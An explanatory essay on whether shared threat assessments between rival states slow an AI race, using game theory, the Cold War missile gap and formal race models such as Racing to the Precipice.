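# Whether shared threat assessments between rival states reduce AI racing

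## Arms races and shared estimates: the basic ideas

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up weapons, or the technology behind them, each partly because the other is doing so. Governments in a race seldom know exactly how strong the other side is, what it intends or how dangerous the technology may be, so they act on estimates. The two sides' estimates can differ widely, so it seems natural to expect a race to slow once both sides share the same ones.

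A shared estimate may not slow a race, because the same fact can calm one government and alarm another. Suppose two countries learn that their programmes are level. The government that had feared it was years behind can ease off, while the one that had thought itself comfortably ahead now has a reason to hurry. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found similarly mixed effects in a formal model, where states that discover a wide gap between them compete less and states that discover a narrow one cut safety drastically to win.

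### What rivals estimate, and how they come to share it

A threat assessment is a state's estimate of what a rival or a technology could do to it, and how likely that is. It can cover the rival's capability (what it can build, and how soon), the rival's intentions (what it would do with an advantage, and whether it would hold back if others did), and the danger of the technology itself, whoever builds it. With AI, the most serious worry is that developers lose control of a system more capable than they are.

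Estimates of these three things can change independently. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) points out that a state will welcome growth in another's power if it sees the other as a likely ally. The same number of missiles can therefore reassure or frighten a state, depending on its estimate of the other's intentions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI can't be counted the way planes can, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate. Two governments may well look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead.

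Rivals can come to share an estimate in four ways. One government can disclose facts about its own programme. Both can exchange data on agreed items. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), for example, discusses a plan under which the United States and China would each declare their computing power and inspectors would count the chips. Experts from both countries can study a question together and agree on a joint conclusion. An outside body can issue a report that both governments accept. A joint study is probably the best way to estimate how dangerous the technology is, since neither side needs to reveal much about its own laboratories. An estimate of capability requires someone to disclose information, and a government that receives a one-sided disclosure will question the other's motives.

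It also matters whether each side knows that the other has reached the same estimate. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) distinguishes private knowledge from common knowledge, in which each party knows something, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. Neighbours who watch an act of vandalism through gaps in their curtains have only private knowledge, because none of them knows that the others saw it. Nobody can think through an endless chain, and in the paper's experiments people mostly inferred it from the fact that an event was public. Participants watched videos in which, for example, two security guards saw a coffee spill. When the two observers had seen the event in plain view of each other, 89.5% of participants accepted that the observers could hold beliefs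 about each other's beliefs to any depth, compared with 17.5% when each had watched unseen.

Security guards differ from ministries, but the result suggests why two governments that announce the same conclusion together achieve more than two intelligence services that reach it privately. A shared threat assessment is therefore an estimate that both rivals hold and that each knows the other holds.

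### The security dilemma

Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis's article made this problem, the security dilemma, a standard idea in the study of international relations. A country that builds a navy to protect its shipping can also use it to raid other countries' coasts, so its neighbours have to plan for that whatever the country intends. Likewise, AI can strengthen a country's cyber defences and also break through a rival's.

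Jervis argues that two errors of judgement make matters worse. Leaders may fail to see that their own arms frighten the other side, and then take its response as proof of aggression. Because each government is wrong about what the other believes, two states that want only to keep what they have can end up arming against each other. Better estimates of intentions would help, but only up to a point, because leaders cannot bind their successors and a rival that is content today may not be content in ten years.

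### What counts as racing in AI

Racing means developing faster, spending more or taking fewer precautions than one would if the rival were not competing. Speed alone therefore does not prove a race, since a company may build quickly because customers are waiting. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a road map towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, with more than $53 billion of investment. Rendall and colleagues nonetheless doubt that China as a state is racing towards superintelligence, because they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

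Much of the spending goes on computing power, or "compute", meaning the chips, data centres and electricity a laboratory uses. In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its compute between serving customers, research that makes models more capable and research that makes them safer. At full speed, it gives half of its compute to capability research and 5% to safety research, though these figures describe a scenario, not any real company. A laboratory could therefore race without buying more chips, by moving the 5% from safety to capability research.

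Governments can cut precautions too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a view shared by Republicans and Democrats in Washington that regulation must not hamper the country's ability to outcompete China. Races also tend to breed secrecy, as Rendall and colleagues warn, and secrecy makes a shared estimate harder to reach. The alternative to racing is pacing, which means developing no faster than safety work allows while keeping the ability to resume full speed.

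### Two games

The effect of a better estimate depends on what each side stands to gain. Two games from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, illustrate the main possibilities. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off staying silent than betraying each other. In the stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau, hunters who all keep to their posts will catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit the others get nothing, so each will stay only if he expects the rest to stay.

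One small model can produce both. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country either restrains itself or races, and one of them is certain to develop AGI first. If either races, the technology becomes more dangerous for both.

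In this invented example, coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. If both countries race or both hold back, each has an even chance of coming first, so its expected prize is 6. If only one races, it has a three-in-four chance of coming first, so its expected prize is 8 and the other country's is 4. Each country's payoff is its expected prize, minus a shared loss of 1 if either country races. Each cell below lists Country A's payoff first.

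| Prisoner's dilemma (shared cost 1) | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| A races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If B restrains, A gets 7 by racing and 6 by restraint. If B races, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraint. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both countries race and get 5 each when they could have had 6. Now suppose the shared cost is 4 and everything else stays the same.

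| Stag hunt (shared cost 4) | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, A now gets 6 from restraint and only 4 from racing. If the rival races, A should still race, because racing gives it 2 and restraint gives it 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither country gains by changing course alone.

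Suppose A is unsure what B will do and puts a probability *p* on restraint. Racing raises A's expected prize by 2 in either case, from 6 to 8 or from 4 to 6. Call this gain *g*. Racing brings the shared cost *c* on A only if B would have held back, because otherwise the damage is coming anyway. A therefore does better to restrain itself when *p* × *c* is greater than *g*, or

*p* > *g* / *c*.

With a cost of 4, A should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. With a cost of 20, any probability above one in ten is enough. With a cost of 1, *p* would have to exceed 2, which is impossible. Information about the rival's intentions can therefore change behaviour in the stag hunt but cannot, by itself, change it in the prisoner's dilemma, where A is better off racing even if it is certain that B will hold back.

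In that inequality, a threat assessment's estimate of capability affects *g*, its estimate of intentions sets *p*, and its estimate of the technology's danger sets *c*. A new estimate of the danger can therefore turn either game into the other. Abraham and colleagues conclude that agreement can sustain a race as well as ease it. If Washington and Beijing come to agree that being first is worth more than the risk, their agreement locks them into the race.

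The example also shows why private agreement is not enough. Suppose each government has secretly concluded that the cost is 4 but believes the other still puts it at 1. A government that puts the cost at 1 always does better by racing, so each expects the other to race. Each therefore races too, and gets 2 instead of 6, even though their estimates are identical.

People in laboratories do respond to this second layer of belief. Jansson and Eriksson (2015), in *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game*, had 234 students play a stag hunt for money with strangers. Cooperation paid 150 Swedish kronor if the partner also cooperated and nothing otherwise, while the safe choice always paid 100. Cooperating therefore made sense only for a player who thought the partner was more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. The researchers used a questionnaire to label each student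 a high or low truster. Students cooperated 58% of the time with partners they knew to be high trusters and 31% with low trusters. They also responded to what their partner knew about them. When both players knew a student's label, students labelled high cooperated 52% of the time and students labelled low 31%. Real differences in trust might explain part of that second gap, but the labels also predicted choices in a follow-up experiment that assigned them at random. The stakes were small, and governments face more complicated choices.

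Inspection works in the same way. Jervis argued that when each side is willing to cooperate if it expects the other to, being able to inspect relieves immediate fears and gives warning of later dangers.

### Which game is the AI race?

Much of the disagreement among writers comes from what they include in the payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone loses ground, so both cut safety to the minimum. That follows from the formula, but the formula has no term for disaster, and without one a stag hunt cannot arise. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which includes this risk, a developer facing low risk keeps going whatever its rival does, while a developer facing high risk stops if and only if its rival stops. *Equilibrium Strategies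 on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation.

The forum essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* compares a lone builder's gamble with a world in which nobody builds. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster passes 10%, no matter how bad losing the race would be. In the RAND model, the threshold does depend on how bad losing would be, because somebody always builds AGI and a country that holds back still has to live with whoever builds it first. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether "restraint" would mean a halt or slower progress toward AGI.

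Some of the people building AI describe preferences that fit a stag hunt. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement is very hard to get. Such remarks are easy to make, and neither man speaks for a state.

The two tables leave out a good deal. They treat the rivals as equals, whereas Roussel and colleagues find cases in which the leader has reason to pause and the laggard, seeing a small chance to overtake, has reason to race. They also describe a single choice. States that meet repeatedly can reward restraint and punish cheating, which makes cooperation more feasible even in the prisoner's dilemma. Information then becomes valuable there too, because reciprocity depends on being able to tell cooperation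 from defection, as Oye (1985) stressed in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. AGI may offer less room for this than most rivalries, since the repeated version of the RAND model ends when one side reaches AGI. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate models of international conflict and that attention should go to enforcing agreements instead. The tables are still useful for distinguishing the things a shared estimate might change.

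A shared estimate might correct an exaggerated view of the rival, reveal that the contest is close, or show that both sides think the technology is dangerous. Its effect may also depend on whether each side can see in time that the other has slowed down, whether rivals have reason to be honest about their strength, and whether a third party threatens them both.

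## Correcting an exaggerated estimate of the rival

The most hopeful case for shared estimates is one in which a government has overestimated its rival. Suppose a government wants as many missiles as its rival. The rival has 50, but the government believes it has 200, so it builds 150 more than it needed. The rival was content with 50, but now that it faces 200, it starts building too. An accurate estimate at the start would have prevented both the 150 extra missiles and the rival's response.

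George Rathjens, a scientist who served on American defence panels, thought in 1969 that nobody could curtail the arms race without reducing uncertainty about the adversary, as Michael Krepon recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). Emery-Xu and colleagues mention a similar danger in races for new technology, where a state that overrates its rival may put too much into capability and so raise the risk of disaster. But correcting the estimate helps only if the exaggeration is driving the buildup and the correction comes before the weapons are built. The Cold War is an unusually well-documented case for checking both conditions.

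### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That November, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner if it ran a crash programme. The United States planned to have 24 by 1960 and 65 by 1961. Politicians called the difference the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it a theme of his campaign for president in 1960.

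Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode, reprints a chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan traces where the 500 came from. Air Force intelligence had earlier predicted about 500 Soviet long-range bombers. It based this partly on the floor space of a Moscow aircraft factory and partly on a belief that Moscow wanted to strike a long list of American targets, which would take about that many planes. CIA economists then studied photographs of the planes' tail numbers and found that the last digit was always between 0 and 4. This meant the factory was making bombers in batches of five, rather than ten as the Air Force had assumed, so the forecast was about twice too high.

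The CIA won the argument only after Sputnik had shifted attention to missiles. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence then kept the number 500 and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". The agencies had corrected the figure but not the assumption about Soviet aims behind it.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and he bragged that its factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, that the important thing was "that Americans believed in our power". But the first Soviet ICBM needed a lot of support equipment and a fuel that crews could not keep in the rocket for long, and the Soviet Union deployed it at only one operational site.

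American agencies disagreed about how fast the Soviet missile force would grow, and they recorded the disagreement in their National Intelligence Estimates, the joint forecasts on which presidents relied. In August 1960 the Army and Navy expected 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, the CIA expected 400 and the Air Force expected 700. The table compares the agencies' forecasts approved in February 1960 with their corrected estimate of September 1961 and the actual number of Soviet launchers.

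| Date | Joint forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast, February 1960 | Corrected estimate, September 1961 | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (in September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | 91 |

The Arms Control Association counts only two deployed Soviet ICBMs at the end of 1960, but the difference hardly matters when the errors are this large.

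The forecasters had little evidence beyond some test flights and rough guesses about factory capacity. Bird and Bird point out that the most inflated forecasts came from the service that stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, says he believed that the Air Force had acted in good faith and that the episode showed how little anyone knew. Both views may be right, since people can sincerely prefer the assumptions that suit them. British analysts, who worked from much the same raw intelligence but made different assumptions, came closer to the truth about Soviet ICBMs, though they did rather badly on shorter-range missiles.

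Photographs eventually settled the question. To rule out large hidden deployments, analysts needed pictures of nearly everywhere missiles might be. The American U-2 spy plane had made 24 flights over the Soviet Union without covering most of those places. In August 1960 a single Corona satellite brought back more usable film than all those flights together. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, also reported in the spring of 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax.

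By September 1961 the agencies were confident enough to issue a new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department has since published. They now estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers and would have 75 to 125 by mid-1963. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50 in mid-1961 and 250 two years later. At the end of June 1961 the United States had 42 ICBMs and another 80 missiles in Polaris submarines. The gap in ICBMs was about ten to one in America's favour.

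### What the United States did with the truth

The new administration had understood the main point months earlier. Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, told WGBH that by February or March 1961 he and McNamara had concluded that the missile gap was "a hundred and 80 degrees off". McNamara told reporters much the same. If fear of Soviet missiles was driving the American programme, it should then have shrunk.

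The American missile force grew after the September estimate. Within days, the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* proposed having 900 Minuteman missiles, a new ICBM, in hardened underground silos by mid-1967, and another 100 on mobile launchers. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), given in San Francisco that September, McNamara said the country had 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 656 launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers.

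One reason is that the administration had inherited or already made many of the decisions. McNamara wanted $8.9 billion for long-range nuclear forces in the 1963 budget, of which $6.9 billion would pay for earlier decisions. Neither he nor the Air Force disputed a plan for 600 fixed Minuteman missiles by mid-1964. McNamara also did not write his proposals in response to the new estimate. He sent out a version on 29 August, three weeks before the agencies revised their figures, and Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, objects to it in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* (1961). The draft that reached the White House still put the number of Soviet launchers at 25 to 50, about twice the new estimate.

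Rivalry between the services also pushed the number up. The Air Force asked for 2,300 fixed and 300 mobile Minuteman missiles by mid-1967. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), Gilpatric recalls that the Air Force feared falling behind the Navy, whose submarine missiles were already in production. Air Force officers lobbied so hard that the secretary of labor, who had visited the missile sites to settle some strikes, went to the president to argue their case. After months of argument, McNamara and Gilpatric settled on 1,000, which looks restrained next to the Air Force's requests.

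It is harder to say whether the better estimate helped McNamara resist demands for more weapons. He argued mainly that the extra weapons the Air Force and Navy wanted would destroy few extra targets and cost about $10 billion over five years. He also rejected a force able to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, partly because it might provoke an arms race. Neither argument depends on the Soviet force being tiny. He even calculated that if the Air Force's worst forecast came true, the two countries would each have about 850 ICBMs in mid-1964. Still, he would probably have found it much harder to refuse 2,600 Minuteman missiles while Congress believed hundreds of Soviet ICBMs were already in place.

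Satellite photographs could not show how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. McNamara wrote that the size of the Soviet force in the mid-1960s was "still subject to Soviet decisions which may not yet have been made", but he had to plan for it. His list for 1967 had between 1,350 and 2,200 targets, including 450 to 1,300 ICBM sites, most of which the Soviet Union had not yet built. The analysts who cut the count in September still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable, and they thought that 100 to 150 new launchers a year would be feasible from about 1963. As with the bombers, they had revised their estimate of the rival's capability but not of its intentions.

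McNamara dealt with the remaining doubt by buying extra. Krepon quotes a conversation from December 1962, more than a year after the correction, in which McNamara advised Kennedy to take the stated requirement for strategic forces and "double it and buy it". Kennedy had expressed a similar instinct during the missile gap controversy, when he said that in an age of uncertainty he wanted the country "to err on the side of security", according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

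In the 1967 speech McNamara defended planning for the "worst plausible case", but he conceded that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about planned Soviet forces. Because he oversaw the buildup, his concession is strong evidence that better information can restrain an arms race. However, he was referring to information about Soviet plans. He had had a fairly accurate count of Soviet missiles since 1961, and that had not prevented the buildup.

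The number of Minuteman missiles did stop at 1,000, but the surviving papers often give reasons other than better intelligence. In late 1963 McNamara cut a planned increase from 200 missiles to 50, and one reason he gave, according to *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, was the risk of problems with an improved model still under development. Competition also moved from the number of missiles to their warheads. In a later *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he recommended keeping the 1,000 missiles but fitting 400 of them with several warheads each, which could strike separate targets.

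### Gilpatric's speech and the Soviet build-up

On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric told a meeting of businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia, that even after a surprise attack, American forces could hit back with at least as much as the Soviet Union could launch by striking first. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long excerpts. Kennedy had read the speech in advance. The administration wanted to warn Moscow off Berlin, where the two sides were in a dangerous dispute over Western access, and to persuade its European allies to strengthen their conventional forces. Nobody intended the speech as a step towards mutual restraint.

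Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had, but he learned from Gilpatric that the Americans knew it too and would say so in public. From then on the two governments fully shared an estimate, since both held it and each knew that the other did. There is little reason to think this calmed Moscow, because Khrushchev had been using boasts as a cheap substitute for missiles and the boasts no longer worked.

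The Soviet Union increased its ICBM launchers from 38 in mid-1962 to 91 a year later and kept building more. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to freeze their numbers, the Soviet Union had about 1,600, including some still under construction, and the United States had 1,054.

The build-up was already under way before the speech, though the order of events makes the speech look like the cause. A second-generation Soviet ICBM had exploded at its launch site in October 1960, another new type had flown in April 1961, and American satellites were photographing new missile bases by that June. Penkovsky had warned in the spring that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because it could direct its whole economy to the task. The speech, or the American missiles behind it, could at most have made the build-up larger or faster.

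Historians and former officials still dispute how much the Soviet Union was reacting to the United States. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, see little reason to blame American programmes for the Soviet build-up. They cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon which concluded that Soviet leaders responded to American advances in technology, but built so many weapons mainly because their vast arms industry depended on steady production. The three work at a think tank and are arguing against critics of American nuclear modernisation, but they also quote an official Pentagon history that found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and no simple cycle of action and reaction.

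The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* gives American missiles a bigger role in the Soviet buildup. It describes Soviet leaders as willing to make sacrifices to match or exceed American deployments, a willingness American forecasters failed to foresee. The two accounts may be compatible, since industry could explain why production continued and the American lead could explain why the leaders were willing to pay for it. To the extent that industry drove the buildup, even an accurate estimate of American strength would not have slowed it.

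### The opposite error

Americans did not always exaggerate Soviet strength. In a 1974 essay in *Foreign Policy*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared the Pentagon's past forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers with what the Soviet Union later deployed. He found that the forecasts had been too low for most of the 1960s. He rejected the usual view that inflated estimates had frightened America into building weapons it did not need, and he dismissed the theory of action and reaction as a "portentous tautology".

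Wohlstetter's point about the forecasts has held up fairly well. In the Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), McNamara told the president that the Soviet Union was deploying ICBMs in hardened sites faster than the previous year's estimate had predicted. But he added that the deployment had not exceeded the "higher than expected" case on which the United States had based its own programme. This weakens Wohlstetter's conclusion, because the low estimate does not show that the United States had built too little.

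Paul Warnke, who later became President Carter's arms control negotiator, replied to Wohlstetter in "Apes on a Treadmill", arguing that unnecessary weapons would only bring a comparable response from the other side. But Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, told Congress in 1979 that Soviet spending had not responded to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Krepon, who sympathises with arms control, thinks the two countries did react to each other, though not always in lockstep. He also notes that Wohlstetter never denied that they were competing and mostly wanted the United States to compete harder.

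Two years after Wohlstetter's essay, CIA director George H. W. Bush let a panel of outside critics examine the same secret material as the agency's own analysts. The panel, known as Team B and led by the historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the CIA had been understating Soviet ambitions and that Moscow was seeking superiority. Its own forecasts were inaccurate. For example, it suggested that the Soviet Union might have built 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was less than half that.

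The disputes of the 1970s suggest two problems with shared estimates. First, if governments sometimes underrate their rivals, accurate figures will sometimes speed a race up, as Wohlstetter hoped they would. Second, shared data may not produce agreement about intentions. In the Team B exercise, two groups of Americans with the same files and the same country to defend could not agree on what the Soviet Union wanted. Two rival governments that exchanged every missile count they had might not agree about each other's intentions either.

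### When the correction comes too late

The most extreme case of a mistaken estimate is probably the wartime fear of a German atomic bomb. Many scientists urged the United States to build the weapon because they thought Germany might get there first. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that uncertainty about German progress is part of the reason the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, favoured speed over safety. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged delay so that his colleagues could do more calculations. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, but some remained worried until the first test.

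In November 1944 Alsos, an American scientific mission that followed the Allied armies across Europe, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. The German threat had been the justification for the Manhattan Project. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project around the end of that year when he learned that the Germans had given up, but almost everyone else stayed. The project tested a bomb on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

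The estimate of Germany had started the American bomb project, but by late 1944 the project no longer depended on it. The United States had spent enormous sums on factories that were about to deliver, and it was still fighting Japan. In 1947 *Newsweek* quoted Albert Einstein, who had signed a 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt of a German bomb, as saying that had he known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". His regret was about the decision of 1939. When Washington learned in 1944 that the Germans would fail, the news changed almost nothing.

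The Minuteman decision falls between these cases. In September 1961 an accurate estimate came too late to stop the first 600 missiles, but the Air Force had only requested the next 2,000. McNamara could refuse most of them because he was confident, he wrote, of finding out in time to expand if the Soviet Union began building far beyond the forecasts. He was raising production capacity to more than 60 missiles a month and estimated that a new Minuteman would take about 26 months to deliver. Without confidence that he could respond in time, even an accurate count of Soviet missiles would have given him little reason to wait.

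## Learning how close the rival is

The missile gap ended when Washington learned that the Soviet force was far smaller than feared, which should have calmed it. But an accurate estimate can just as easily show that the rival is almost level. History offers few clear cases in which both sides of a technology race knew exactly where they stood, so researchers have mostly used mathematical models to study how this knowledge affects racing. Several build on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) of a race to create the first powerful AI.

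### A race between teams that can cut corners

In this model, several teams compete to build AI first. Each has a capability *c*, a number between 0 and *µ* with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

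A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Enmity, *e*, runs from 0, when a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter *µ* measures how much capability counts compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. That point seldom changes who wins when *µ* is 10, but when *µ* is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any team that takes all of them.

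Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. They find it under three assumptions about information:

- With no information, teams do not know even their own capability.
- With private information, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'.
- With public information, everyone knows everyone's.

A shared assessment of capability moves rivals from private to public information, so the comparison between those two cases is the most relevant. Complete ignorance is also more plausible than it sounds, because developers may not know how hard the problem is or which approach will work, although they know what money and staff they have.

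### Two teams, step by step

Suppose two teams each have an enmity *e* of 0.5. If neither knows anything about capabilities, both choose the same level of safety *s* and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected utility by *d*/2. Cutting safety stops being worthwhile when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(2*e*). With *e* = 0.5, this gives *s* = *µ*, so both teams take every precaution once *µ* reaches 1.

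A team that knows its own capability has more reason to gamble if it is weak, because it would seldom win by being careful. A strong team would probably win anyway, so cutting corners mostly makes its own victory more dangerous. With two teams, each team's equilibrium safety level is *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1, where *c* is its capability and *e* is the enmity between the teams. With an enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.6 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a team with a capability of 1.5 or more takes every precaution.

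When both capabilities are public, only the gap between them counts. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The follower can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*) × *s* to it. Or it can overtake, but to make up the gap it has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − gap, so overtaking is worth about *s* − gap. Overtaking is the better choice if *s* − gap is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* > gap/*e*. The leader can therefore afford to be only this careful:

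leader's safety = gap / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

If the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. At that level the follower has an expected payoff of 0.2 whether it overtakes or stays behind. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower would get 0.3 by staying behind and almost 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake. If the gap is 0.5 or more at the same enmity, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

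The overall probability of disaster is the average over all the capabilities the teams might have. The table shows this probability for two teams with an enmity of 0.5.

| *µ* | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Making capabilities public reduces the risk when *µ* is 1 and increases it when *µ* is 2. With private information, the risk comes from weak winners, and a weak team can win only if its rival is weak too. The chance that both are weak falls with the square of *µ*, so doubling *µ* cuts it to a quarter. With public information, the risk comes from close contests, and doubling *µ* only roughly halves the chance of a close contest.

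The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* announces that danger increases the more teams know about each other, but the body of the paper is more careful. It notes that public information can be safer than private information when *µ* and enmity are both low. For two teams, the formulas put the switch at

*µ* = ((1 + *e*)² + *e*²) / (3*e*),

as long as enmity is no higher than about 0.62. Above this value of *µ*, public information is riskier. The switch comes at 1.67 when enmity is 0.5 and at about 4.1 when enmity is 0.1, so rivals who dislike each other less gain from openness over a wider range. Emery-Xu and colleagues print the same condition with (1 + *e*) cubed. This must be a slip, since it would put the switch at 2.4 for an enmity of 0.5, and the table shows that public information is already riskier at 2.

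### What disclosure does to a particular pair

Averages may be of little use to two governments deciding whether to share assessments, because any two rivals have one specific gap between them. The table below applies the two safety rules to four pairs of teams, again with an enmity of 0.5.

| Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Risk if private | Risk if public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
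| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Comparing the two rules shows that disclosure makes a race safer, or at least no more dangerous, when the leader is more than 1 + *e* times as capable as the follower. This threshold is 1.5 times at an enmity of 0.5 and 2 times at an enmity of 1.

Because every capability is equally likely, the leader is far enough ahead in two-thirds of races when enmity is 0.5, and in half when enmity is 1. Disclosure therefore helps or does no harm in at least half of all races, but it can make the rest much more dangerous. When *µ* is 2, public information raises the average risk even though it makes at most a third of races more dangerous, because two strong teams that were being careful become reckless when they learn they are evenly matched.

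Governments may learn from a joint assessment that the gap between them is narrow. They cannot choose to learn only reassuring news, and if they already knew the gap was wide, they would have little need for the assessment.

### When a small lead does not settle the race

In Armstrong's model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. This makes close contests especially dangerous, because a team that is slightly behind can win by cutting safety slightly further. But real research involves luck. In a plain summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager mention that the Soviet programme discovered that graphite could slow neutrons, a step towards the atomic bomb, but failed to apply the discovery, and Enrico Fermi became the first to use it.

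Their model, which concerns two states, keeps Armstrong's set-up but adds a contest success function, a formula that turns a lead into a chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)).

Here "lead" is the difference between the two scores, exp is the exponential function and *m* is decisiveness, which measures how surely a small lead wins the race. If *m* is 0, each state has an even chance whatever it does. As *m* grows without limit, the formula approaches Armstrong's rule that the higher score always wins.

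The effect is easiest to see when two states know that they are exactly level. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d* × *m*/4. As before, winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing, and the cut costs *d*/2. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives *s* = 2/(*m* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1. The table uses an enmity of 0.9, which is the value in the paper's main example. (The paper writes enmity as *η*.)

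| Decisiveness *m* | Chance that a lead of 0.2 wins | Safety chosen by two level states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 69% | 0.56 |
| 6 | 77% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.22 |
| 20 | 98% | 0.11 |

Two bitter rivals who know they are evenly matched take every precaution when decisiveness (*m*) is 2 and almost none when it is 20. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners on safety improves the odds of winning too little to justify the extra risk of disaster.

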